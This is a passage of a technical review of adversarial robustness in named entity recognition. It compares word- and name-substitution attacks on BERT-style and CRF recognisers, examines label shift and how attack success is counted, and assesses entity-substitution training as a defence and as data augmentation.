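Researchers can run attacks of this kind without writing them from scratch. Simoncini and Spanakis (2021), in *SeqAttack*, adapted TextAttack, a Python library for attacking text classifiers, to work on recognisers. The user combines a way of changing the text, a set of limits on the changes, a search method and a goal function, which measures how close the attack is to succeeding. For a sentence with n entity words, the goal function is

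$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i, \qquad g_i = \begin{cases} 1 - p_i & \text{if word } i \text{ still has its correct label} \\ 1 & \text{if it has a wrong one} \end{cases}$$

where pᵢ is the recogniser's probability for the correct label. Context words add nothing to the sum, so the search gets no credit for making the recogniser see a name where there is none. A stricter version also gives no credit when a word's tag only changes from "beginning" to "inside" of the same type, or the reverse.

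Simoncini and Spanakis attacked a BERT recogniser on 256 CoNLL sentences that it had labelled almost perfectly. They allowed each attack 512 queries to the recogniser and two minutes per sentence. BERT-Attack, which takes its replacement words from BERT, caused at least one error in 44% of sentences after changing 22% of the words. CLARE, which can also insert words, succeeded in 37% but changed 70% of the words. A program that paraphrased whole sentences succeeded in 18%.

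The 44% is a share of sentences, so it can't be compared directly with the 36.3% of Dirkson and colleagues, which is a share of entities. In the sentences where BERT-Attack succeeded, the recogniser mislabelled only 20% of the entities on average, which is roughly 9% of entities overall.

F1 fell much further under BERT-Attack, from 98 to 79. Most of the loss came from precision (which Simoncini and Spanakis call accuracy), which fell from 98 to 72, while recall fell from 99 to 88. So the new words often led the recogniser to mark names that weren't there, although the goal function doesn't reward this.

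### Attacking without the recogniser's scores

Dirkson's attack and SeqAttack both need the recogniser's scores, which many online services don't provide. *Resilience of Named Entity Recognition models against adversarial attacks* (Walkowiak, 2025) attacks two Polish recognisers without using scores. The program hides each context word in turn and counts how many predicted entities change. It then replaces the words that caused the most changes, one at a time, with neighbours from a set of Polish word vectors, making five altered sentences for each name.

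Liner2 is an older type of recogniser, a CRF that uses hand-built features such as spelling patterns and grammatical forms. WiNER is a newer type, a Transformer like BERT, fine-tuned from a Polish language model. KPWr is a mixed collection of Polish texts, and CEN contains economic texts.

| Dataset | Recogniser | F1 before | F1 after | Names missed before | Names missed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
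| KPWr | Liner2 (CRF) | 86 | 84 | 33.6% | 28.5% |
| KPWr | WiNER (Transformer) | 89 | 85 | 5.1% | 4.1% |
| CEN | Liner2 (CRF) | 88 | 86 | 23.8% | 26.9% |
| CEN | WiNER (Transformer) | 92 | 91 | 1.7% | 2.2% |

Walkowiak concludes that Liner2, the CRF model, is more robust than WiNER, mainly because WiNER's performance dropped far more when the names themselves changed. The context attacks add little support for this. WiNER lost more F1 than Liner2 on KPWr but less on CEN, and it still scored higher on both. Liner2 also missed 7 to 12 times as many names as WiNER. It can miss a third of the names and still score 86 because this F1 also counts the O labels on context words.

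### Letting a language model choose the words

Lin and colleagues' altered OntoNotes data includes a fixed test set in which only the context is changed. For each sentence, their program hides up to three nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs, and BERT fills the gaps from left to right. The program picks from the suggestions that BERT ranks between 100th and 200th, which should fit the grammar but be less expected than the top ones. It makes several versions of each sentence and selects those that lower the score of the BLSTM-CRF, the weakest recogniser in the study. It changed 15,664 words in total, about two per sentence.

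| Recogniser | Original | Context replaced | Context replaced and names swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLSTM-CRF | 84.6 | 77.3 | 32.4 |
| spaCy | 87.3 | 81.8 | 40.1 |
| Stanza | 87.9 | 83.0 | 51.7 |
| BERT-CRF | 90.6 | 85.8 | 54.6 |
| Flair | 90.7 | 86.1 | 55.3 |
| RoBERTa-CRF | 92.4 | 87.2 | 58.5 |

The BLSTM-CRF lost the most, 7.3 points, as expected since the edits were chosen to hurt it. The others lost between 4.6 and 5.5 points. Pretraining helped much less here than against new names. RoBERTa-CRF, the best recogniser, lost slightly more than Stanza.

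Lin and colleagues compared the names mislabelled after the entity swap with those mislabelled after context replacement. The overlap (names in both sets divided by names in at least one) was only 0.04, which they take as a sign that the two attacks expose different weaknesses. But the overlap could not have been large, because the sets differ so much in size. RoBERTa-CRF's recall was 91.8 on the original text, 63.7 after the swap and 87.0 after context replacement, so the swap caused new errors on about 28% of the names and context replacement on about 5%. Even if the larger set contained every name in the smaller one, the overlap would be 0.17. If the two kinds of error were unrelated, it would be about 0.05. The result therefore fits unrelated weaknesses and rules out a common cause, such as a group of hard sentences that fail under any change.

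Srinivasan and Vajjala used a similar method but did not select edits by how much they hurt the model. They hid up to three random context words per sentence and had a language model fill them in. They also swapped entities in two ways, by shuffling names and by inserting names from Faker. The table compares the F1 after the context change with the lower F1 from the two swaps.

| Test set | Recogniser | Original | Names swapped | Context replaced |
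|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003, English | TNER | 91 | 84 | 84 |
| CoNLL-2003, English | Stanza | 92 | 85 | 85 |
| CoNLL-2003, English | Flair | 92 | 86 | 85 |
| MultiCoNER, English | TNER | 81 | 76 | 75 |
| W-NUT 2017 | TNER | 60 | 63 | 58 |
| CoNLL-2003, German | multilingual BERT | 83 | 80 | 78 |
| CoNLL-2003, German | Stanza | 85 | 82 | 81 |
| CoNLL-2003, German | Flair | 83 | 78 | 81 |
| MultiCoNER, German | multilingual BERT | 70 | 55 | 53 |
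| MultiCoNER, Hindi | multilingual BERT | 62 | 55 | 52 |

Small edits to the surrounding words could change an entity's predicted label. Stanza labelled Indianapolis a location in "Indianapolis closes with games at Kansas City and Cincinnati" but an organisation after the text was changed to "Indianapolis begins with games". Srinivasan and Vajjala admit that the original label is debatable, since a team plays the games, but the edit does not justify changing it.

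They also put about 500 sentences from each English dataset through Quillbot, a commercial paraphrasing tool, and dropped those where they could no longer match up the names. F1 on the remaining paraphrases was 72 to 80 on CoNLL and 64 on MultiCoNER, but 65 on W-NUT, higher than on the original tweets and comments. These scores cover fewer than 400 sentences per dataset, and there are no scores for the same sentences before paraphrasing, so the drops may come partly from which sentences were selected.

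Chen, Neves and Solorio (2023), in *Context-aware Adversarial Attack on Named Entity Recognition*, compared ways of choosing and replacing context words. They chose words at random, by part of speech, by grammatical links to the name, by whether they were in noun phrases near the name, or by gradients, which estimate how strongly each word affects the labelling of the name. They replaced each word with a suggestion from RoBERTa or a random synonym from WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning.

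Replacing five words in each sentence lowered a BERT recogniser's F1 by 10 to 20 points. RoBERTa's suggestions lowered it much more than WordNet's synonyms did, though they left the sentences only slightly less similar to the originals. A synonym keeps most of the original word's meaning, whereas a language model's suggestion only has to fit the gap, so some of the extra drop may come from losing context that helped identify the entity.

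Choosing which words to replace at random or by gradients did the most damage, though random choice also changed the sentences' meaning more. Choosing only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs did the least damage in most cases. Lin and colleagues limited their edits to these words, and Dirkson and colleagues also left out stop words. Neither attack could change "from" in "flew from Bari", so both may underestimate how much recognisers depend on context.

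The effect was weaker on W-NUT, and Chen and colleagues suggest that a recogniser can't rely heavily on context in short, misspelled posts. For ordinary BERT, however, the search by Dirkson and colleagues had its highest success rate on W-NUT. The two measures differ because a recogniser that starts with a low F1 has fewer points to lose, while the success rate counts only the names it had got right.

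### Do recognisers memorise names?

Lin and colleagues base their claim that recognisers memorise names on a comparison of their two attacks. They reason that a recogniser that uses context should cope with an unfamiliar name in a familiar sentence, whereas one that has memorised names should cope with changed context. RoBERTa-CRF lost 29.0 points when the names changed and 5.2 when the context did, and the other five recognisers also lost more when the names changed.

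Replacing names was a harder test than replacing context words. The recognisers had already failed on the replacement names, while the context edits were chosen only for the damage they did to the BLSTM-CRF. The program also replaced 93% of the names but only about one context word in nine.

Even with a fairer match, a small drop in performance would not show whether a recogniser uses context. "Jetted from Bari" gives a reader as much information about Bari as "flew from Bari" does, so a recogniser that understood context perfectly would lose nothing when a synonym replaces a word. A recogniser that ignored context and knew the name would also lose nothing. A large drop is more informative because it shows that the recogniser was using the words that changed.

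Srinivasan and Vajjala's results suggest that the gap Lin and colleagues found is largely due to how they chose the names. When both the names and the context words were chosen at random, replacing the context hurt performance at least as much as either entity swap in nine of the ten rows above. Search attacks gave the opposite result. Dirkson's entity attack had at most 50 names to try, while the context attack had up to 50 synonyms for each word it could change. Even so, the entity attack made BERT mislabel 97.5% of the CoNLL entities, and the context attack made it fully mislabel 36.3%. BERT evidently depends more on the name than on any small set of context words, though the difference between the attacks is much smaller if partial successes count.

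In *Adversarial Named-Entity Recognition with Word Attributions and Disentanglement*, Jin, Vinzamuri and colleagues report a result that seems to contradict the memorisation claim. They measured each word's importance with integrated gradients, a method that moves step by step from a blank input to the real one and adds up how much each word changes the output. On CoNLL, context words made up 98.9% of the words rated most important, compared with 83.2% of all words. On OntoNotes the figures were 96.1% and 91.1%. They conclude that recognisers are heavily biased towards context.

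These shares don't show that context decides an entity's type. Most of a recogniser's tags are O tags on context words, and each context word naturally matters for its own tag. Unless the method measures importance only for the tags of names, it will favour context words for that reason alone.

The attack results in the same paper also suggest that names matter more than context. Replacing up to three context words per sentence cut BERT-CRF's F1 on OntoNotes from 90.3 to 79.6, while replacing up to three entity words cut it to 51.1. Jin and colleagues then adjusted the word representations so that names were identified as important more often, and the attack's success rate on CoNLL rose from 25% to 36%. If context words had mattered most, shifting the attack towards names should have weakened it.

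However, the context-only result of Jin and colleagues weakens Lin and colleagues' memorisation claim. Both attacks changed at most three words per sentence, but BERT-CRF lost 10.7 points under Jin and colleagues' edits and 4.8 under Lin and colleagues' edits. The small drop that supported the memorisation claim was therefore partly due to weak edits.

Agarwal and colleagues avoided the problem of choosing edits by giving BERT only the words or only the context. They also ran this comparison on two other datasets, and the gap between words and context was unusually wide on CoNLL.

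| Test data | Full sentence | Word alone | Context alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 51.6 |
| Wikipedia sentences (trained on CoNLL) | 75.2 | 58.0 | 52.2 |
| MUC-6, an older news dataset | 96.7 | 76.5 | 73.5 |

Recognisers score 12 to 20 points higher with the full sentence than with the word alone, which they could not do by only memorising names. On two of the three datasets, context alone works nearly as well as the word alone. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that recognisers favour names on CoNLL because, in the cases the team examined, relying mainly on context would have given the wrong answer almost as often as the right one. Favouring names therefore makes sense as long as the names stay the same.

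The most direct test uses sentences where the name suggests one type and the context another. Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021), in *Context-aware Adversarial Training for Name Regularity Bias in Named Entity Recognition*, collected 5,275 such sentences from Wikipedia. One, from an article on the rugby league player Kenny Bromwich, calls him only "Bromwich", which a standard recogniser took for an organisation. The team kept a sentence if that recogniser was confidently wrong and a simple program that uses only the neighbouring words was confidently right. A person then removed the few sentences where the context didn't determine the type. A control set used the same names in their usual sense, for example Obama the president instead of Obama the Japanese city.

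Fine-tuned BERT scored about 75 on the conflicting names and at least 94 on the control set. It found the boundaries of nearly all the names, so almost all its errors were wrong types. Older networks that used word representations from a pretrained language model without fine-tuning it scored between 28 and 43 on the conflicting names, although they did about as well as BERT on the standard tests. Neither using a larger BERT nor training on OntoNotes, which is four times the size of CoNLL, improved the scores.

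When a name's usual type conflicts with the context, fine-tuned BERT follows the context in about three cases out of four, so memorisation is at most a partial description of its behaviour. In the remaining quarter it assigns the usual type, even though the neighbouring words give the answer. That error rate is close to the 27 to 33% of conflicting Sanskrit names that fine-tuned models mislabelled in *Padārtha*. Ghaddar and colleagues picked sentences that another recogniser had already got wrong, so the error rate on ordinary ambiguous names is probably lower.

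## Checking altered sentences and measuring the damage

A drop in F1 on altered text shows a weakness in the recogniser only if the original labels are still correct for the altered sentences. If they aren't, correct predictions are scored as errors. Even when the labels are correct, the measured damage depends on whether researchers count failures by sentence or by name, and on whether they treat a name with the right span but the wrong type as an error.

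### Edits that change the correct label

*Attack Named Entity Recognition by Entity Boundary Interference* (Yang, Wu and Zhao, 2023) uses the term label shift for edits that make a sentence's original labels wrong. A program from a standard attack toolkit changed "Ceremony for the 2000 Sydney Paralympics" to "Tournament for the 2000 soccer Paralympics". The original labels still mark "soccer" as a place, so the attack counts as a success when a recogniser correctly stops tagging the word. In a Chinese sentence, "world peace" became "WTO peace", which replaced an ordinary word with the name of an organisation.

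Altering a sentence is less likely to change the correct label in text classification than in named entity recognition. A negative film review usually stays negative when one word changes. A recogniser has to label every word, so any edit can create a name, remove one or change its type. Even an edit elsewhere in the sentence can change a name's type. In an example from Chen and colleagues, Wilson is a company in a sentence about rackets but becomes a person when "guidance" replaces "rackets".

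To keep the labels valid, Dirkson and colleagues replaced names only with names of the same type, and context words only with synonyms. A swap can still make a sentence false, as when "Tokyo is the capital of Japan" becomes "Tokyo is the capital of China". They accept this because a recogniser should label the last word as a country whichever country it is, and because real text also contains false statements. Simoncini and Spanakis added a rule to BERT-Attack that stops it from replacing a context word with a name, such as "Amsterdam".

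Yang and colleagues nevertheless list *RockNER* and *Breaking BERT* among attacks that suffer from label shift. Their two examples don't support that, since "soccer" is not a name of the same type as "Sydney" and "WTO" is not a synonym of "world". But an attack can replace names only with names of the same type, and other words only with synonyms, and still go wrong.

One cause is that some entity types are broad. CoNLL has a single label for all locations, so the program could replace "U.S." with the village of Tavildara. The label "location" is still formally right, but a reader who doesn't know the village may be unable to tell that Tavildara is a location, because a sentence about a government's actions doesn't suggest a village. Dirkson and colleagues found no such mismatches among persons, diseases and chemicals. One swap, for instance, replaced the epilepsy drug clonazepam with another,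 lorazepam.

Sports teams are hard to label because many share a name with a place. A cricket score in CoNLL lists Tasmania against Victoria, and the reference labels mark Tasmania as a location and Victoria as an organisation, although both are teams. Srinivasan and Vajjala had a language model edit the sentence, and it changed only the final full stop to a colon. Stanza then switched Victoria to a location. The switch is a sign of instability, but the new label is hardly worse than the old one. It is similarly doubtful that Stanza made an error when it labelled Timor-Leste an organisation in the football sentence, since the name there refers to a team.

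Synonym lists also mix up word senses. The 50 nearest synonyms of "surfed" in "surfed the Internet" included "paddled". The program replaced "vie" in "to vie for top UN post" with "existence", because *vie* is French for "life". It also turned "open" into "openness" and produced "one dossiers". Such edits rarely change a nearby name's type, but they produce sentences that nobody would write, so a failure on them is weak evidence of how the recogniser handles real text.

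Language models can introduce new names when they fill gaps in the context. In one of Srinivasan and Vajjala's Hindi sentences, a vehicle "put into service in 1948" was instead put into China in 1948. "China" is a location, but it replaced an ordinary word, so a recogniser that tags it correctly is marked wrong under the old labels.

Any procedure that keeps the edits that most lower a recogniser's score will also collect edits that change a correct label, which makes the old labels invalid. Suppose 5% of edits do this, and the recogniser, judged by the old labels, fails on 90% of them and on 10% of the valid edits. The invalid edits that appear to succeed are then 4.5% of all edits and the valid ones 9.5%, so about a third of the apparent successes are invalid. Lin and colleagues made several versions of each sentence and kept those that lowered one recogniser's score. A version in which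 BERT had inserted a new name would have had a good chance of being kept.

### What human readers say

Dirkson and colleagues had people rate the grammar of altered sentences from CoNLL and BC5CDR on a five-point scale. For each dataset, the raters saw 100 original sentences and 100 from each attack. The four raters, two for each dataset, were doctoral students with a background in linguistics. The table gives their average ratings.

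| Rater | Dataset | Original sentences | Context attack | Entity attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | CoNLL | 3.51 | 3.05 | 3.30 |
| Rater 2 | CoNLL | 4.34 | 3.68 | 4.37 |
| Rater 3 | BC5CDR | 4.43 | 3.86 | 3.85 |
| Rater 4 | BC5CDR | 4.78 | 4.35 | 4.67 |

Context attacks lowered every rater's average by a statistically significant amount, though never by a full point. Dirkson and colleagues found no significant effect of entity attacks. Rater 3 was unusual in having nearly identical averages for the two attacks.

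The raters agreed only weakly. Weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.353 on CoNLL and 0.177 on BC5CDR, whose biomedical text the raters found difficult. Rater 2's average score for attacked sentences was higher than rater 1's for unaltered ones, so scores can be compared reliably only within a single rater.

These ratings also don't test for label shift, because nobody asked the raters whether the labels still fitted. "Tournament for the 2000 soccer Paralympics" is grammatical, so raters could accept it even if its labels were wrong.

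Researchers have asked people to judge the labels of altered texts more often in text classification than in named entity recognition. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), 378 people judged whether texts were positive or negative. They gave the dataset's label to 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the altered texts. The 17-point difference is a rough estimate of how many labels the edits made wrong. It varied by attack and was not significant for four of the nine attacks.

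*On the Robustness of Language Encoders against Grammatical Errors* (2020) reports a smaller check with better results. Two of the researchers judged 200 attacked examples alongside the originals, and their answers stayed the same for about 88%. The original annotators for one of the two tasks had agreed with each other only about 92% of the time, so ordinary disagreement may explain most of the changed answers.

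The wording of the question put to human raters matters too. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people whether the changes preserved a sentence's meaning, rather than whether the two sentences were "similar". They argue that people will call two sentences similar whenever only a few words differ. Their scale ran from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and they proposed 4 as the minimum. Sentences altered by TextFooler, the classifier attack that Dirkson and colleagues adapted, averaged 3.28.

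Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's limits until people agreed that the altered sentences kept their meaning. The new limits required a similarity of at least 0.9 between the old and new words and 0.98 between the old and new sentences, and added a grammar checker. The attack's success rate on one set of film reviews fell from 86.6% to 10.6%.

Dirkson and colleagues used similarity limits of 0.5 and 0.8. The median similarity of their successful context attacks on CoNLL was 0.928. If the two programs measure similarity the same way, more than half of these attacks would fail a limit of 0.98. This suggests that stricter limits would sharply reduce the attacks' success rates.

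For entity recognition, it matters more that an altered sentence's labels are still correct than that its meaning is preserved. Changing "Japan" to "China" alters the meaning but not the labels. Rewriting "the Italian capital" as "Rome" adds a location, even though the meaning stays the same. The surest check is to have people label the names in the altered sentences.

### Auditing a sample by hand

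A small audit needs two people who know the dataset's labelling rules, and a day or so of their time.

1. Draw 100 sentences at random from those on which the attack succeeded. Label shift is most common there, so a sample of all altered sentences would understate the problem.
2. Mix in 50 unaltered test sentences and remove all labels.
3. Have both people mark every name and its type, working separately.
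4. Count a sentence as shifted if the two agree with each other but not with the old labels. Count it as ambiguous if they disagree with each other.
5. Compare these counts with the results for the unaltered sentences, where any mismatch comes from the dataset or the readers.
6. Correct or remove the shifted sentences, and publish the score before and after.

A sample of 100 sentences gives only a rough estimate. If 12 are shifted, the true share could plausibly be between 7% and 20%.

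The audit also corrects the success rate. If, for example, 12% of Dirkson and colleagues' successful context attacks on CoNLL were invalid, the rate would drop from 36.3% to 31.9%. This would be a lower limit, because their program stops at the first edit that works and might have found a valid one if it had continued.

A test set that other researchers will reuse should be checked more strictly. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), a collection of altered texts for several language tasks, had five people judge each example and kept only those that at least four people gave the original label.

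### Counting successful attacks

*Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) defines the attack success rate as the number of successful attacks divided by the total number of attacks. This definition is clear for a classifier, since each text has one label, but researchers testing recognisers have differed on what counts as one attack and what counts as success.

| Study | What the program attacks | What counts as a success |
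|---|---|---|
| Dirkson and colleagues | each name that the recogniser had labelled correctly | the whole name gets a wrong label |
| Simoncini and Spanakis | sentences that the recogniser had labelled almost perfectly | at least one name is wrong |
| Yang and colleagues | sentences with at least one name | any predicted tag changes |

Suppose an edit makes a recogniser label Bari an organisation in "Nadia Petrov flew from Bari to work for Reuters", while it still labels the other two names correctly. The attack succeeded completely if we count by sentence, but only one of the three names is wrong, so the sentence's F1 is 66.7.

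Failure rates tend to be higher per sentence than per name, because a sentence counts as a failure if any of its names fails. The OntoNotes sentences that Yang and colleagues attacked contain 2.45 names on average. If each name independently has a 10% chance of failing, about 23% of such sentences will contain a failure.

Yang and colleagues use the loosest rule. It compares the new predictions with the old ones rather than with the correct labels, so a recogniser that corrects an earlier mistake after an edit also counts as fooled.

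Dirkson and colleagues report partial successes separately, so anyone comparing their success rate with a fall in F1 should add the two rates together.

The modification rate is the share of words that an attack changed, and it also has more than one definition. By Simoncini and Spanakis's count, changing "flew" to "jetted" in the example alters one of nine words, or 11%. Dirkson and colleagues divide by context words only, which gives one in five, or 20%. Both groups average the rate over successful attacks only.

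#### One attack, two verdicts

In the entity-only test of Lin and colleagues, RoBERTa-CRF's F1 fell from 92.4 to 63.4. Yang and colleagues ran their own version of the same attack, RockNER, against a RoBERTa recogniser on the same English dataset, and it succeeded on only 17.1% of sentences. RoBERTa looks fragile when judged by the loss in F1 but fairly robust when judged by the success rate.

The different units don't explain this, because the error rate per sentence should be higher than the rate per name. The entity swap by Lin and colleagues caused new errors on about 28% of names. With 2.45 names per sentence, independent errors would affect about 55% of sentences, and counting every sentence with any changed tag should give an even higher figure.

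Yang and colleagues' edits must have differed from Lin and colleagues'. Yang and colleagues' altered sentences differed from the originals by 2.1 words on average. Lin and colleagues' context edits alone changed about two words per sentence and caused new errors on about 5% of names. That works out to about 12% of sentences, not counting those where the recogniser only makes the new error of tagging ordinary words as names.

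The 17.1% figure is close to what a context attack alone would produce. It could also come from a milder entity swap that didn't first remove the names the model already recognised. Attacks with the same name can differ in strength, so reports should give the number and kind of edits alongside the success rate.

### Strict and span-only scoring

Entity-level F1 uses strict scoring. Span-only scoring, which Srinivasan and Vajjala call "exact", ignores the type. They compared the two on test sets in which they had shuffled the names and also replaced context words. These scores come from a different program than the F1 figures in the earlier tables, so the German scores don't match exactly.

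| Test data | Strict, original | Strict, altered | Span only, original | Span only, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003, English, all names | 91 | 82 | 95 | 92 |
| – persons | 96 | 87 | 98 | 92 |
| – locations | 92 | 85 | 96 | 95 |
| – organisations | 89 | 75 | 94 | 91 |
| – miscellaneous | 83 | 79 | 89 | 88 |
| MultiCoNER, German, all names | 73 | 61 | 81 | 73 |
| MultiCoNER, Hindi, all names | 62 | 48 | 73 | 61 |

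On English news, the recogniser still found most names but often gave them the wrong type. Organisations lost 14 points under strict scoring but only 3 under span-only scoring, which ignores the type. For persons, however, two-thirds of the loss remained under span-only scoring. In Hindi, the loss was almost the same under both rules (14 and 12 points), so the recogniser had trouble finding the names at all.

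The RockNER result is also less severe under the same comparison. RoBERTa-CRF scores about 24 points lower on swapped names than on unchanged ones if only fully correct labels count, but about 14 points lower if names with the right span but the wrong type count too.

The right rule depends on the application. A program that blanks out every name in a document can tolerate a wrong type as long as it finds the whole name, but a search engine that lists companies needs the correct type.

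### How much a defence recovers

Defences against these attacks usually win back only part of the lost F1. The recovered share expresses the gain relative to the loss:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{F1_{\text{defended, attacked}} - F1_{\text{undefended, attacked}}}{F1_{\text{undefended, clean}} - F1_{\text{undefended, attacked}}}$$

Suppose a recogniser scores 90 on clean text and 60 on altered text. After retraining with a defence, it scores 69 on the altered text. The attack lowered the score by 30 points and the defence recovered 9 of them, so the recovered share is 9/30, or 30%.

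The ratio can mislead when the attack did little damage. If a recogniser falls from 92 to 90 and a defence lifts it to 91, the recovered share is 50%, but a one-point gain could easily be due to chance. Label shift also distorts the ratio. If 6 of the 30 lost points in the first example came from invalid labels, the real loss was 24 points and the defence recovered 37.5% of it.

The formula also leaves out the defended recogniser's score on clean text. If that score fell from 90 to 88 and one sentence in twenty is altered in practice, the defence gains roughly 0.05 × 9 = 0.45 points on the altered sentences and loses 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 points on the rest, so most users would be better off without it. A defence can also raise the clean score, for instance by adding useful training data. Part of its gain on altered text is then general improvement that has little to do with the attack. Reports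 should therefore always give the defended recogniser's clean F1 along with the recovered share.

### Running the attack again

A search attack finds edits that fool one recogniser. Another recogniser may handle those edits well but have just as many weaknesses of its own. Testing a defended model on the sentences that fooled the undefended one will therefore make the defence look stronger than it is.

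The effect can be very large. In *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020) attacked a BERT classifier that judged the sentiment of film reviews. They then retrained it on the same data, changing only the random seed, and tested the new copy in two ways. The table shows the new copy's accuracy on two datasets under TextFooler.

| Test | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| First copy, clean text | 92.0 | 97.3 |
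| First copy, under attack | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| New copy, on the sentences that fooled the first copy | 45.4 | 76.6 |
| New copy, with the attack run again | 3.5 | 1.6 |

The new copy had no defence, yet its recovered share on the old sentences, calculated with accuracy instead of F1, was 46% on SST-2 and 78% on IMDB. The gain vanished when the researchers ran the attack again. Models they trained on attacked examples, a common defence, also did well on the fixed sentences and poorly after a new attack. Some papers didn't state which test they had used, so Si and colleagues had to email the people who wrote them to find out.

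A fair test repeats the whole search on the defended model, with the same edit limits and number of tries. Simoncini and Spanakis did this with their retrained recognisers.

A fixed altered test set doesn't need a second run if nobody chose the edits to fool a particular model. Shuffled names and names from Faker meet this condition. The RockNER test set meets it only partly, because Lin and colleagues kept only names that their recognisers got wrong. A defended copy could score better on those names just because it came from a different training run. The remedy is to retrain the undefended recogniser with new seeds and use the copies' average score on the same set as the baseline.

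### Seeds and separate names

Several random seeds are also needed to tell a small gain from chance. Dirkson and colleagues trained each recogniser three times. Their entity attack on CoNLL had a success rate of 97.5%, with a standard deviation of only 0.04. But the share of those successes in which BERT missed the name entirely, rather than giving it the wrong type, was 21.3% with a deviation of 12.3, so a single run could have given 10% or 33%. Srinivasan and Vajjala averaged their defended recognisers over ten seeds and tested the differences for significance. Lin and colleagues give one score for each recogniser, which is enough to show a loss of 29 points but not to confirm a gain of one or two.

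The names used in training also have to stay out of the test. Otherwise a defence can score well because the recogniser has memorised the new names, when the test should detect such memorisation. Srinivasan and Vajjala trained on 60% of their altered test sentences and tested on the other 40%. They shuffled the names across the whole test set before splitting it, so a name that occurs several times could end up in both parts. They also scored the defended recognisers on the original test set, although the training data now included edited copies of its sentences.

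To avoid this, researchers can split the list of replacement names in two before editing any text, and use one half for training and the other for testing. They should also put names that share a word in the same half, because a recogniser trained on "Omar Haddad" has an advantage when "Leila Haddad" appears in the test.

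## Training on sentences with substituted entities

Researchers mostly use entity substitution to enlarge small training sets, and with a few hundred labelled sentences or fewer it usually raises F1 on clean text. It has worked poorly as a defence. In a test by Lin and colleagues, it recovered about 4% of the F1 that a recogniser had lost to an entity swap. Training on sentences produced by the attack has given much larger gains, but some of those gains probably come from overlap between the training and test data.

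### Making the new sentences

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Take a labelled training sentence.
2. Decide at random for each name, with a fixed probability p, whether to replace it.
3. Draw a new name of the same type from a list.
4. Insert the new name and adjust the tags to its length.
5. Add the new sentence to the original training data, and train on the mixture.

Suppose the training data contain "Nadia Petrov flew from Bari to work for Reuters" and "Omar Haddad left Siemens for a job in New York". The program keeps Nadia Petrov and replaces the other two names in the first sentence:

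| Nadia | Petrov | flew | from | New | York | to | work | for | Siemens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-PER | I-PER | O | O | B-LOC | I-LOC | O | O | O | B-ORG |

Dai and Adel (2020), in *An Analysis of Simple Data Augmentation for Named Entity Recognition*, call this method mention replacement. They tried values of p, the probability of replacing each name, from 0.1 to 0.7 and made 1, 3, 6 or 10 copies of each sentence, then chose the combination that worked best on development data. When p is low, a copy is more likely to be identical to the original. For a sentence with three names, the chance of that is (1 − p)³, which is 73% when p is 0.1 and 3% when p is 0.7.

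Substitute names can come from the training data or from an outside source such as Wikidata. Names from the training data are readily available and already labelled, but the recogniser has been trained on all of them. An outside source supplies unfamiliar names, but someone has to check that their types match the dataset's labelling rules.

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Generator*, substitute names from the training data. They first train a recogniser on the original sentences, and they keep a new sentence only if this recogniser labels the new name correctly. This check removes sentences in which the new name doesn't fit, but it also removes valid sentences that the recogniser mislabels, which are the most useful for training a defence. By contrast, when Lin and colleagues built their test set, they kept only the names that recognisers got wrong.

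Replacing entities with others of the same broad type can produce odd sentences. In CoNLL, nationalities and events share the label "miscellaneous", so "EU's German wing" can become "EU's World War Two wing", an example from *Entity-to-Text based Data Augmentation for various Named Entity Recognition Tasks* (2022). The tags are still correct, so the sentence does less harm in training than in a test, where a failure on nonsense is hard to interpret. But the same paper found that plain replacement raised clean F1 much less than generating new text to fit the new names, and it attributes the difference to sentences like this one. Finer classes, such as the Wikidata classes that Lin and colleagues used for their test set, would prevent most of these sentences but would require linking every training name to Wikidata.

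There is no good rule for how many altered copies to add to the training data. In *An Experimental Study on Data Augmentation Techniques for Named Entity Recognition*, Torres, de Moura and colleagues (2024) added up to five times the original amount of data on four datasets and trained ten models for each setting. Mention replacement gave a statistically significant gain in four cases, where the best amounts of extra data were 50%, 75%, 100% and 500% of the original.

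### Gains on clean text

Dai and Adel tested mention replacement on materials science papers and patient reports. The table gives the clean F1 of a recogniser built on SciBERT, averaged over five runs.

| Training sentences | Materials science, original data | With mention replacement | Patient reports, original data | With mention replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 68.1 | 70.5 | 35.1 | 40.1 |
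| 150 | 72.7 | 73.3 | 62.7 | 64.2 |
| 500 | 77.3 | 76.7 | 70.2 | 70.8 |
| All (1,901 and 13,868) | 79.8 | 80.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 |

The benefit is largest with 50 sentences and has almost gone by 500. Torres and colleagues found the same pattern. Out of 50 combinations of dataset, training size and recogniser, mention replacement helped significantly in only the four mentioned above, and none of those had more than about 560 training sentences. On the full training sets, training without extra data worked best in seven cases out of eight. These counts favour mention replacement, because Torres and colleagues report the best result from several amounts of extra data for each combination. However, their program used only a random number of the words in each new name, which could produce broken names and make the method less effective.

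Zeng and colleagues report bigger gains in Chinese with 100 to 500 training examples, counting partial overlaps as correct. F1 rose by an average of 5.2 points on hospital records and 4.4 points on a general dataset with ten entity types. They also report an average gain of 8.7 points on a third dataset, of clinical text, but its BERT results for 400 and 500 examples are identical to those for the hospital records. One of the two sets of results was presumably copied by mistake, so the 8.7-point average is unreliable.

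CoNLL-2003 has about 15,000 training sentences and OntoNotes about 60,000. These studies give little reason to expect substitution to improve scores on unaltered text with training sets of that size.

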